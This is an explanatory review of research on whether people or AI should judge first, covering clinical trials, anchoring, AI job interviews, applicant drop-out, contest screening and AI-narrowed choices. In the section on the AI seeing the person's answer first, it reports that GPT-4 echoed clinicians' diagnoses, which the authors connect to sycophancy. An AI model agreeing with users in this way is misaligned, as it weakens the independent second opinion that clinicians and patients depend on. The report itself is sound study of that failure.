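Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the AI second, but this measure is nearly useless here because only 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. The AI alone scored 94% and raised fewer false alarms than either group, though it missed 18% of the findings that were present, slightly more than the radiologists did. The study had 19 participants, enough to show that order affects agreement but too few to detect modest effects on accuracy.

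### A trial with 70 clinicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 70 physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The AI was GPT-4 with instructions written for the trial.

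In one group, 27 clinicians gave the case to the AI and could read its analysis before answering. In the other, 43 clinicians first answered using conventional resources, such as Google or a medical reference site. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

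The group that saw the AI's response second averaged 75% with conventional resources before seeing it and 82% afterwards, so the same people improved on the same cases. The group that saw the AI's response first averaged 85%, but these were different people, and chance differences between the groups could account for some of the gap between their score and the other two.

After adjusting for differences between cases and between clinicians, Everett and colleagues estimated a 3.0-point difference in favour of AI first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The interval includes zero, so the trial didn't establish that either order was better. The trial also had little statistical power, meaning it could have missed a real difference, so it didn't establish that the orders are equally good either.

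The researchers had planned for at least an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Judging by the width of the interval, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, but only about a one-in-four chance of detecting one of 3 points. Detecting 3 points reliably would have taken roughly five times as much data. The researchers also based their plan on the number of cases instead of clinicians, which overstates how much information the data hold, because four cases from one clinician carry less information than one case each from four clinicians. Still, given the interval, a large advantage for judging first looks unlikely in this setting.

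Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. That is about a third of a point on a four-point scale. The groups did about equally well at giving evidence for and against each diagnosis. A hospital would care more about the actionable decisions, but they were one of several secondary outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will reach significance by chance. The researchers also used a simple t-test, which ignores that each clinician contributed several cases. The result is therefore a good reason to run another trial, but only weak support for changing a hospital's procedures.

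Clinicians who judged first were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists had been. After they saw the AI's response, their scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One possible reason is that they had to decide explicitly whether to revise. The AI also showed its diagnoses beside theirs and critiqued each one, while the radiologists saw only flags and percentages.

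That comparison appeared automatically when the AI went second but was optional when it went first, so the trial did not test the effect of order alone. Six clinicians in the AI-second group also did not follow the procedure, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. The researchers kept them in the analysis, as is standard, but this may have obscured the difference between the groups.

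The paper gives three figures for the AI working alone: 90% in the abstract, an average of 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. All three appear to describe the same 30 AI answers, five for each case. A few poor answers could have pulled the average below the median. The abstract's 90% is probably the median rounded up, set beside the clinicians' averages, though the paper doesn't say so. If so, the fair comparison is 87% for the AI alone against 85% and 82% for clinicians using it. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI alone and clinicians using it, but nothing in the trial suggests that the clinicians improved on the AI.

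### When the AI sees the person's answer first

The AI anchored on the clinicians too. When it went second, it received their diagnoses along with the case, and its instructions told it to analyse the case independently before considering them. Everett and colleagues later took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's analysis contained all three diagnoses a clinician had proposed for the same case. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had received the clinician's answer and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

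The researchers hadn't planned this check, and it covered only two of the six written cases. But the difference between 14 matches in 29 and 1 in 29 is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI's analysis didn't necessarily get worse, because it listed five diagnoses and could include the clinician's three while adding two of its own. Still, repeating the clinician's diagnoses leaves less room for ones the clinician hadn't considered, which are the main reason to ask for a second opinion. Everett and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training may encourage it, since people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

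A second opinion is worth less when the person or AI giving it has seen the first, even if it is usually right. Suppose a clinician and an AI each choose between two diagnoses for 200 patients. On their own, the clinician is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors. Now suppose the AI sees the clinician's answers and adopts them for a random half of the patients.

| Outcome | AI judges every case alone | AI adopts the clinician's answer in half the cases |
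|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 120 | 135 |
| They agree and are wrong | 10 | 30 |
| They disagree | 70 | 35 |

When the AI judges alone, a diagnosis that it and the clinician agree on is right 92% of the time. When it copies the clinician, this falls to 82%. The clinician gets more reassurance, but it is less reliable, and the number of errors that no disagreement reveals rises from 10 to 30.

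Telling the AI to ignore the clinician's answer evidently isn't enough. The software has to run the analysis without that answer, in a fresh session, and save the result before anyone adds the clinician's view. A separate request can then compare the two. The case file also needs care, because a note such as "suspected pneumonia" contains an opinion as well as facts. A recruiter's comments on an application could do the same.

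Breast screening has long used a similar process with two human readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes how two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently, with arbitration when they disagree. Programmes vary in how much information the readers share.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a similar rule with an AI as one of the two judges. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. They applied the rule to more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. The rule was on average 4.45 points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

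Commitment to an earlier answer explains much of the difference. When people already had an answer and the AI correctly contradicted it, they switched 34% of the time. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of such disagreements. The second person was worse at catching the AI's mistakes, rejecting 47% of its wrong answers, while people who received the AI's answer as advice rejected 80%. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so the rule gained more from accepting correct answers than it lost from accepting wrong ones.

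The rule also needs more labour. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of the gain may come simply from having another person look. In a real organization, the second person would probably also know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which could change how they judge. Berger and colleagues couldn't reproduce that effect because they recombined old answers.

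### Changing what the AI shows

Anchoring on an AI's answer is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. When the experts had only ten seconds, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

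Anchoring doesn't account for all of the AI's weight. The AI's estimates contain information about the true percentage, so the experts' second estimates might have somewhat resembled them even if the experts hadn't seen them. No comparison group repeated the task without the AI to test this. A weight near one half can also be sensible, since it is reasonable to average two equally good estimates. The average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

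But laboratories often need to know only whether the figure is above a threshold, such as the 25% required for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 560 estimates, the experts followed the AI across that threshold 67 times, which made a right answer wrong in 38 cases and a wrong answer right in 29. So the AI improved the estimates on average, but the changes in classification were more often for the worse.

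One way to avoid this is to show the evidence and leave out the verdict. Le and colleagues tried it with people sorting houses into low, medium and high price bands. For each band, the software showed how strongly each feature of the house, such as its age, counted for or against it:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this band) ÷ P(feature | the other bands)]

The weight is positive if the feature is more common in this band than in the others, and negative if it is less common. People who saw the evidence for all three bands but no prediction made more accurate decisions than people who saw a prediction and the evidence for it. They also over-relied on the AI less, but ignored slightly more of its correct predictions.

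Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no such gain in accuracy but did find a change in the kind of mistakes people made. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than people without AI, so they were more prone to false acceptances and less prone to false rejections. The shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence to say yes as people without AI. Knowing more about the task made people more accurate but did not prevent the shift.

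Decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds when the recommendation was left out, against 28.9 with a plain recommendation. Across two thousand applications, the difference is about 11 hours. A company might accept the delay if false acceptances are expensive, but a manager who measured only accuracy would see no reason to.

There is also little sign yet that seeing the evidence before the AI's answer makes people better judges later. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practised checking health claims, some with the AI's answer first and some with the evidence first. About eight days later, when they judged new claims without an AI answer, the evidence-first group did no better and may have done slightly worse. The AI had been right on every practice claim, so participants had no AI errors to catch. The groups also differed in whether they committed to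 an answer and what feedback they saw, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate.

One possible compromise is to show people two answers instead of one, so that they have to choose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

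People improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller improvement could easily be chance. This is still better than the sharp fall that Shi and colleagues reported when people chose from an AI's list of answers and the AI was wrong. But the order of the two suggested answers also mattered. Xu and colleagues noticed that people anchored on the first and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

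### Who is more likely to be right

Showing the AI's answer first mainly changes how often people accept it when they would otherwise disagree. Whether accepting it helps depends on who is right in those cases. Suppose that in 100 cases a manager working alone would be right 70 times and the AI 85 times. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 5. Only the AI is right in 25, and only the manager is right in 10.

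If seeing the AI first makes the manager 20 percentage points more likely to accept its answer in any disagreement, the company gains 5 right decisions from the 25 and loses 2 from the 10. That is a net gain of 3. If the manager and the AI swapped accuracies, the company would lose 3 instead. In general:

change in accuracy = extra acceptance × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

The formula works no matter how much their errors overlap, as long as the extra acceptance is the same for right and wrong answers. It matches the direction of the result in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI scored well above the unaided clinicians and the AI-first order did slightly better. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, an INSEAD working paper on teams making predictions, tests the idea more directly. Early advice led to better decisions because teams adopted it more readily. When the algorithm was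 poor, early advice led to worse decisions, and the teams had also put less effort into understanding the problem together.

The formula fails if judging first makes people better at telling good advice from bad. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports such an effect among physicians who thought aloud as they diagnosed. They did best when the advice came after their own diagnosis and worst with no advice. Those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning and were better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect.

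In the example above, suppose that seeing the AI's answer first makes people 20 percentage points more likely to accept its wrong answers, but only 5 points more likely to accept its right ones. The company then gains about one right decision and loses two, even though the AI is more accurate than the people. This may be why good experiments on physicians reach different conclusions. The benefit of judging first depends on how carefully people make the first judgment, and physicians thinking aloud for a researcher may be more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift.

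On the findings with the most reliable answers, seeing the AI first raised the radiologists' accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, seeing the AI first improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The estimates are too imprecise to use as a rule, but they show why over-reliance on wrong answers isn't enough to decide which order is better.

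If the AI is far more accurate than the person, changing the order recovers only part of the difference. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the AI managed 87%. A second person to break ties wouldn't help much. If *h* is each person's accuracy and *a* is the AI's, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of that rule is:

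*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. For the hotel reviews, the total is about 69%, 18 points below the AI alone, because the AI's answer stands only if a person agrees with it.

An organization therefore needs to know how accurate its people and its AI are on the cases it handles. Asking the staff is unlikely to work, since Green and Chen's participants could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. Instead, the organization could have staff record their own answers before seeing the AI's on a random sample of cases, even if the AI normally goes first. It could then check both answers once the outcome is known.

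## What happens when AI screens first and people choose?

In most of the experiments on decision order, people saw the whole case and the AI added a verdict. An AI that goes first can also hand over a shortlist, such as thirty names from two thousand applications, or new information, such as notes from its interviews with every applicant.

An AI that shortens the list removes options for good, while one that gives a verdict leaves them all in place and pushes the manager towards some of them. An AI that provides new information can make the manager a better judge even if its own opinion is worthless. One product can do all three, so a company that makes better hires after buying it won't know which part helped.

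### Interviews for everyone

Structured interviews, in which candidates answer a standard set of job-related questions, take so much staff time that companies usually keep them for a handful of finalists. Software can interview every applicant at the start. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments that tested this at micro1, a recruitment platform. Its software interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and sets a short coding task for technical jobs. The recruiter then gets a report that grades each skill on a four-point scale, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

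For the first experiment, the researchers advertised four engineering jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to the AI interview. They randomly split the 1,108 who completed it between two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw résumés and an automated score for how well each résumé matched the job, but only one group saw the AI's reports. Hiring managers then interviewed the people each group shortlisted, without seeing the reports or knowing which group had picked whom.

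When recruiters had the reports, 46% of the people they shortlisted passed the final interview, compared with 29% when they didn't. Everyone in the sample had completed the AI interview, so differences in willingness to do one can't explain the gap. Recruiters with the reports chose people whose résumé scores were about 6 points lower on average, but 48% of their finalists had at least a "Mid-level" grade in every skill, compared with 23% of finalists chosen without the reports. The résumé scores were clustered near the maximum and did little to separate the strongest applicants.

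The 17.5-point gap is based on only 140 finalists and has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. When the researchers randomly shuffled the group labels, a gap this large appeared about 3% of the time. That test treats each finalist as independent, but one recruiter could choose many finalists, and every recruiter stayed in the same group throughout. If the recruiters with reports happened to be better at their jobs, part of the gap would be due to their skill.

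The second experiment tested the AI interview as a company would use it. One advertisement for a junior frontend engineer, who builds the parts of a website that users see, drew 34,493 applicants. The researchers sent 25,536 of them to the AI interview and the other 8,957 through ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters then picked 35 finalists from each group, and 19 from the AI group passed, compared with 12 from the résumé group.

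That 20-point gap amounts to only seven people. The standard error is 11.8, so the plausible range runs from about −3 to 43 points, and the gap alone doesn't establish that the AI pipeline did better. Adjusting for résumé scores, age and gender raises the estimate to 26 points and makes it statistically significant, but a result from 70 people that is significant only after adjustment is not very firm. The best reason to believe it is that the first experiment, which had a cleaner design, found something similar.

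The recruiters in the second experiment also used the new information as a filter. They could shortlist anyone, but they ignored the 19,133 people who had not completed the interview and concentrated on the 287 who had completed it and met micro1's pass mark. In the first experiment, no recruiter had more than 266 people to review, so each could read every report. Recruiters in the second experiment had thousands of applications, and they probably used the pass label, which micro1 supplied as extra information, to decide whom to consider.

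Neither experiment followed people into the job, and the researchers say they have no data on productivity or on how long people stayed. Some people are good at interviews without being good at the work. An AI interview that selected them would raise the pass rate at the next interview without giving the company better engineers.

Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, also have positions at micro1. The researchers describe the software's scoring method as proprietary and did not have access to its internals, but they hired an outside developer to judge 60 of the interview transcripts without seeing the AI's grades. The developer and the AI agreed on whether an applicant had shown a particular skill in 96% of 180 judgments, and the AI was more lenient in the other seven. This supports the grades but does not show whether they predict performance at work.

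The reports seem to help mainly by checking what résumés claim. About 21% of the people who completed the interview in the second experiment got the AI's lowest grade in at least one required skill they had listed. The researchers also used the platform's past records to predict who would pass the final interview. Adding the AI's grades to résumé data raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Interviews add more for junior applicants because their résumés are short. Both experiments were about junior technical jobs, and Aka and colleagues consider their results the upper end of what such interviews can achieve.

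### An AI interviewer in place of a human one

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, compared an AI interviewer with a human one, whereas Micro1's software added an interview where there had been none. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines, and randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI that spoke by phone, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a language and reasoning test, then decided whether to make an offer.

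Applicants interviewed by the AI got offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a person, a 12% increase, or about one extra offer per hundred applicants. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse candidates. Nearly half of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted lower retention with the AI, and 13% had predicted higher.

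In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired through AI interviews were no less productive than the others. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to the AI's consistency. When many recruiters hold thousands of interviews, some skip topics or ask questions differently, which makes applicants harder to compare. The AI's interviews varied less, though it still responded to what each applicant said.

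Another explanation is possible, because human recruiters evaluated interviews they had held themselves, whereas each AI interview went to a recruiter who had taken no part in it. A recruiter who has just sat through an awkward call may judge the applicant differently from one who reads the transcript. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher, mostly by giving medium scores where they might have given low ones, yet their decisions relied less on those scores and more on the language test. A firm could separate the two explanations by having some recruiters evaluate interviews that a colleague had held.

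The AI interview also saved less work than it might seem to. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those led by people. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI's interviews.

These results come from a much larger sample than micro1's and include what happened after hiring, so they are stronger evidence that an AI that screens first can collect useful information. But they concern one kind of job, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns against applying them to other employers and labour markets. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian became an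 unpaid adviser to PSG in August 2025, after the study ended.

### Who leaves before anyone is judged

An initial screening stage changes who applies as well as who passes, because some people won't complete it. In both of Aka and colleagues' experiments, about 75% of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it. In Jabarian and Henkel's study, only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian and Henkel's applicants, who were in the Philippines, would have had an interview in any case, and a full one took 10 to 20 minutes. Aka and colleagues' applicants, who applied through micro1, had to spend up to 40 minutes with software before a recruiter had considered their application, and many had probably applied to dozens of other jobs.

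Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured this loss directly. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly varied what 3,296 applicants had to do next. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested, 85% did so. When they had to attend a live online interview, 68% did. When they had to record answers to five set questions without an interviewer, 40% finished. The live group had 94 people, so the 68% is less precise than the other figures.

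Expecting to be judged by an AI explains little of the loss. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that an AI would grade their recordings and told others that people would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower with the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. In a separate survey, 606 people with suitable skills imagined being invited to an interview. Those invited to a recorded interview guessed that 35% of applicants had been invited, against 21% for a live interview, and they rated the process as less fair. People who guessed a higher share or rated the process as less fair also said they were less likely to complete the interview. The higher guess for recorded interviews was reasonable, since a company that can interview everyone at almost no cost has less reason to be selective about invitations.

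Avery and colleagues found no sign that the drop-out was mainly among weak applicants, which a company might have welcomed. Among applicants with the top tenth of CV scores, 92% clicked the link and 44% completed the recording, a fall of 47 points compared with 45 for applicants as a whole. These figures show strong applicants leaving at about the same rate as everyone else, although Aka and colleagues describe the deterrence as concentrated among the most qualified. Even an equal rate is a problem for a company that wants the very best people.

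Education, experience, gender and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who finished the AI interview at micro1. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it. This may be because people who finish are looking harder for work. If so, some of the 20-point gap in the second experiment may come from more motivated finalists rather than better-informed recruiters, but the sample is too small to tell.

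A filter's accuracy on the people who reach it therefore gives an incomplete picture. The more useful figure is:

share of suitable applicants who get through = share who complete the stage × share of those whom the AI passes

If a quarter of suitable applicants complete the interview and the AI passes 90% of them, only 22.5% of suitable applicants get through. A company with one vacancy and 34,493 applicants can accept that loss. A hospital trying to fill fifty nursing posts from two hundred applications probably can't, and its records would still show the AI passing 90% of the suitable applicants who completed the interview.

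Drop-out can also offset a benefit that appears later in screening. Avery and colleagues had an AI tool and professional recruiters each grade the 1,019 completed recordings. A shortlist based on the AI's scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women than one based on the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores were also generally at least twice as predictive of applicants' new jobs, employment and seniority a year later. But women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish the recording, and a company that compared only the two sets of scores would miss the women who dropped out.

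The interview also moves work from recruiters to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that recruiters' hours in the second experiment fell from 160 to 82, while about 6,400 applicants spent about 4,170 hours talking to the software. Applicants therefore spent roughly 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved. The estimate for recruiters assumes that the 20-point gap in pass rates is real, but the applicants spent their time whether or not it is.

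A firm might let applicants choose their interviewer as a fair way to limit drop-out, but the choice also gives the firm information about them. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of those who had the choice took the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, a firm that ignores the choice hires more people, including more who are a poor match. If it takes the choice into account, it hires more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if it had assigned interviewers at random. Applicants may also change their answers once they learn which answers score well, which makes the scores harder to interpret over time.

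### Verdicts with and without reasons

Contests for new ideas have a screening problem similar to hiring, but nobody may ever find out which entries were good. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, worked with MIT Solve, which runs contests for ventures with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 entries from its 2024 health equity challenge should go on to the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning screeners could check them against facts, and others were subjective and called for personal judgment.

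GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail for each entry and named the criteria behind each fail. Screeners saw no AI output in one condition, only the AI's recommendation in another, and the recommendation with written reasons in the third. Screeners worked under two of these conditions, with entries picked at random. The AI never removed an entry by itself, and people made every decision, so the study tested AI verdicts as advice.

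Screeners with either form of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than screeners without it. When the AI recommended a fail on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave written reasons. Reasons made no detectable difference when it recommended a pass, or a fail on objective criteria.

So reasons increased deference where screeners had the least to check them against. Screeners can check the application if GPT-4 says an entry has no working prototype, but nothing in the application settles whether an idea is original enough, and that criticism can sound just as convincing. Lane and colleagues also caution that GPT-4's reasons may not describe how it reached its verdicts.

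Data on mouse movements fit this account. Screeners who clicked around more after the AI recommended an objective fail were more likely to overrule it, especially when they could see its reasons. Checking may have led them to disagree, but it is equally possible that people who already disagreed went looking for evidence.

The experiment had no list of correct decisions to compare with, so it is unknown whether the reasons improved anyone's judgment. A higher rejection rate doesn't show that screeners with AI were "more discerning", as Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes them, because rejecting nine extra entries in every hundred at random would also raise the rate. The extra deference to GPT-4 helped only if it judged the subjective criteria better than the screeners did.

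The stricter standard is a worry in a first round because later judges can still reject a weak entry that passed, but they never see a good one that failed. An organizer who wants help with many entries may therefore prefer screeners who are too lenient to ones who are too strict.

Experts were no more resistant to the AI's reasons than community screeners were. This is limited evidence about expertise, because Lane and colleagues counted MIT Solve staff, sponsors and reviewers as experts. A sponsor may know the contest well without knowing much about health care.

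The institute suggests letting AI pre-screen on objective criteria and using it as a sounding board on subjective ones. This fits the results reasonably well, because people can check a rejection based on objective criteria afterwards. But the experiment didn't test either arrangement, so it can't show how many good entries an AI would remove if it applied only the objective criteria.

### When the person must pick from the AI's list

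People can ignore an AI's verdict. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied a stricter arrangement in which the AI removes some options and the person has to choose among the rest. "Sequential" in the title refers to a series of moves over time, though within each move the AI also acts before the person. This design is attractive because people don't have to work out when to trust the AI, which the experiments on advice suggest they do badly.

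The 1,600 participants fought a wildfire in a game played on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, while the fire could spread from the others. The aim was to finish with as many healthy tiles as possible. An AI trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the software faded out the low-scoring ones so the player couldn't select them.

The number of tiles left depends on how close their scores are. The software first rescales the scores at each step so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then applies a simple rule:

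keep a tile if its score ≥ 1 − *ε*

Here *ε* (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far below the best score a tile can be and still be offered to the player. If *ε* is 0.10 and five tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0, the player can choose among the first three. If the second-best tile had scored 0.70, the player would have been offered only the best one. An *ε* of 1 keeps every tile, and an *ε* of 0 in effect leaves the decision to the AI. A shortlist with a fixed length of thirty, by contrast, always has thirty names, whether the thirty-first was nearly as good or far worse.

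The researchers search for the best *ε* by trial and error. The software tries a few widely spaced values over many games, discards the ranges that do clearly worse, and tests the remaining ranges more finely. It also adds a small random amount to the score of every tile except the best, which occasionally lets in a tile that would otherwise have narrowly missed. This makes average results change gradually as *ε* changes, so a poor result at one value is evidence that nearby values are poor too, and the search can skip them.

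The best results came with *ε* between 0.08 and 0.12, which gave players a fairly narrow set of tiles to choose from. These players did about 30% better than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. The measure is close to a count of tiles lost to the fire, so if people on their own lost 100 tiles, the AI would lose about 72 and people choosing from its list about 70. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided people came from the AI, and the human choice added a little more.

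That small gain is notable because the AI was much better at the game than the players, and in such cases people often make the combined result worse than the AI's alone. But the researchers appear to have picked the best values of *ε* from the same games in which they measured the 2.3% advantage, which tends to exaggerate a small difference. A new set of games at the chosen width would be a better test.

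A simpler decision shows why a middling width can win. Suppose there are ten options and one of them is best. The person picks it only if the AI has kept it and the person then recognizes it:

chance of picking the best option = chance it is in the set × chance the person picks it from the set

The following figures are invented, but they follow the usual pattern. A longer shortlist from the AI is more likely to include the best option, but it also gives the person more chances to choose a worse one.

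| Options the AI keeps | Best option is in the set | Person picks it if it is there | Best option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% | 67% |
| All 10 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

This person does best with two or three options. Someone who could pick the best of all ten 85% of the time would do worse choosing from two, because those two include the best option only 80% of the time. In general, a narrow set lowers accuracy whenever the person working alone would be right more often than the set contains the right answer.

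Screening is most likely to remove a good option when the person knows something the AI doesn't. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked with the patient, or a scout who has watched a player in person. The AI ranks the options without that knowledge, so it may remove the option that knowledge favors. In the wildfire game, the AI worked from the state of the game, so the players knew little that it didn't.

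The rule also works poorly when the AI is confidently wrong, because a large gap between its first and second choices shrinks the set to one option even if the gap is unjustified. The person then has no choice in some of the cases where a correction would help most. The system uses the same *ε* in every situation, and the researchers suggest that varying it could improve results. An organization might, for instance, widen the set for kinds of cases where the AI has little experience, or let people reopen the full list when they can say what the AI has missed, but the experiment tested neither change.

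Finding the right width also requires many decisions whose results are known quickly. The participants played 16,000 games, and in one demonstration the researchers gave their search a budget of 30,000, which was possible only because they reused the recorded games. Each game produced a score within minutes. A company that varied the length of its shortlists would wait months to learn how each hire turned out, and even a large company might not hire enough people in a year to tell a good width from a slightly worse one.

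## What happens when people frame the problem and AI finishes it?

A person who goes first can leave the AI different kinds of work. The manager with one vacancy might choose five applicants for the software to rank, as in the human-first order of the 2019 framework. Or the manager might give the software a fact that isn't in the files, such as that one applicant rescued a failing project, and let it assess all two thousand applicants. The manager might also write the instructions, such as "find someone who can take over the German accounts within a month".

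A mistake does different damage in each case. If the best applicant isn't among the five, the software can't find them. If the manager overrates the rescued project, the software's estimate for one applicant is too high, but it still considers everyone else. A mistake in the instructions affects all two thousand assessments, and it is hard to notice because the software did exactly what the manager asked.

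### A model of inherited decisions

Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, use a computer simulation to argue that AI should often go second. Two agents, a "human" and an "AI", each make a chain of yes-or-no decisions, and every decision is either adequate (1) or inadequate (0). An agent's last *K* results determine its next one:

next decision = 1 if (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

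Here *x*₁ is the oldest result in the window and *x*ₖ the latest. The human gives more recent results higher weights (1, 2, 3 and so on), while the AI weights all results equally. If the last four results are 1, 1, 0, 0, the human's weighted average is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3, so the human's next decision is 0. The AI's average is 0.5, and ties count as successes, so its next decision is 1.

The agent that goes second inherits some of the first agent's decisions and treats them as its own history. Sen and Jakkaraju have the human agent give more weight to recent results because people tend to respond to them, and the AI agent weight past results equally because software applies its rule the same way however long the task is. They don't claim that real AI systems average their past results like this.

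Suppose the AI goes second, has a window of four, and inherits four decisions from the human.

| AI's decision | After a good start | After a poor start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 1, 1 averages 0.75, so 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 averages 0.25, so 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 1 averages 0.75, so 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 averages 0.25, so 0 |
| Third | 1, 1, 1, 1 averages 1, so 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 averages 0, so 0 |

By the third decision, the window contains only successes or only failures, and the AI repeats them for the rest of the chain. The pair's score is the average of the human's and the AI's shares of adequate decisions. Over a long chain, a pair with a good start scores about 87.5% (75% for the human and nearly 100% for the AI), and a pair with a poor start scores about 12.5%.

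An AI that ignored what the human handed over and decided at random would be right half the time. The pair would score 62.5% after the good start and 37.5% after the poor one. Random search therefore works well only when the AI follows a weak human.

Sen and Jakkaraju report the same pattern from 1,000 simulated runs at each setting. Joint scores were highest when an equal-weight AI followed a human who had done well. After a weak human, an AI that searched at random did modestly better than one that faithfully refined the human's work. When the AI went first, it generated over 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the human used, even at the best ratio of AI work to human work. They conclude that the usual "AI-first" design wastes much of what the AI produces.

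Part of the human-first advantage comes from how the paper sets up the comparison. It selects the human-first runs in which the human did well, and the human's score makes up half of the joint score. The paper describes no matching selection of AI-first runs in which the AI did well, although a good start by the AI would also carry over to the human.

The equation also doesn't produce some of the behaviour that Sen and Jakkaraju describe. They present the human as volatile but quick to recover from a bad run. Under the equation, however, once an agent is working from its own latest decisions, it can never change course. If at least half of the AI's window consists of successes, the AI adds another success and drops its oldest result, so the number of successes can't fall. The human's weighted total can't fall either, because moving every result back one place lowers it by at most *K* and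 the new success adds *K*. The same reasoning applies in reverse to failures. The simulation may include something the equation leaves out, but the paper's explanation doesn't follow from the printed rule.

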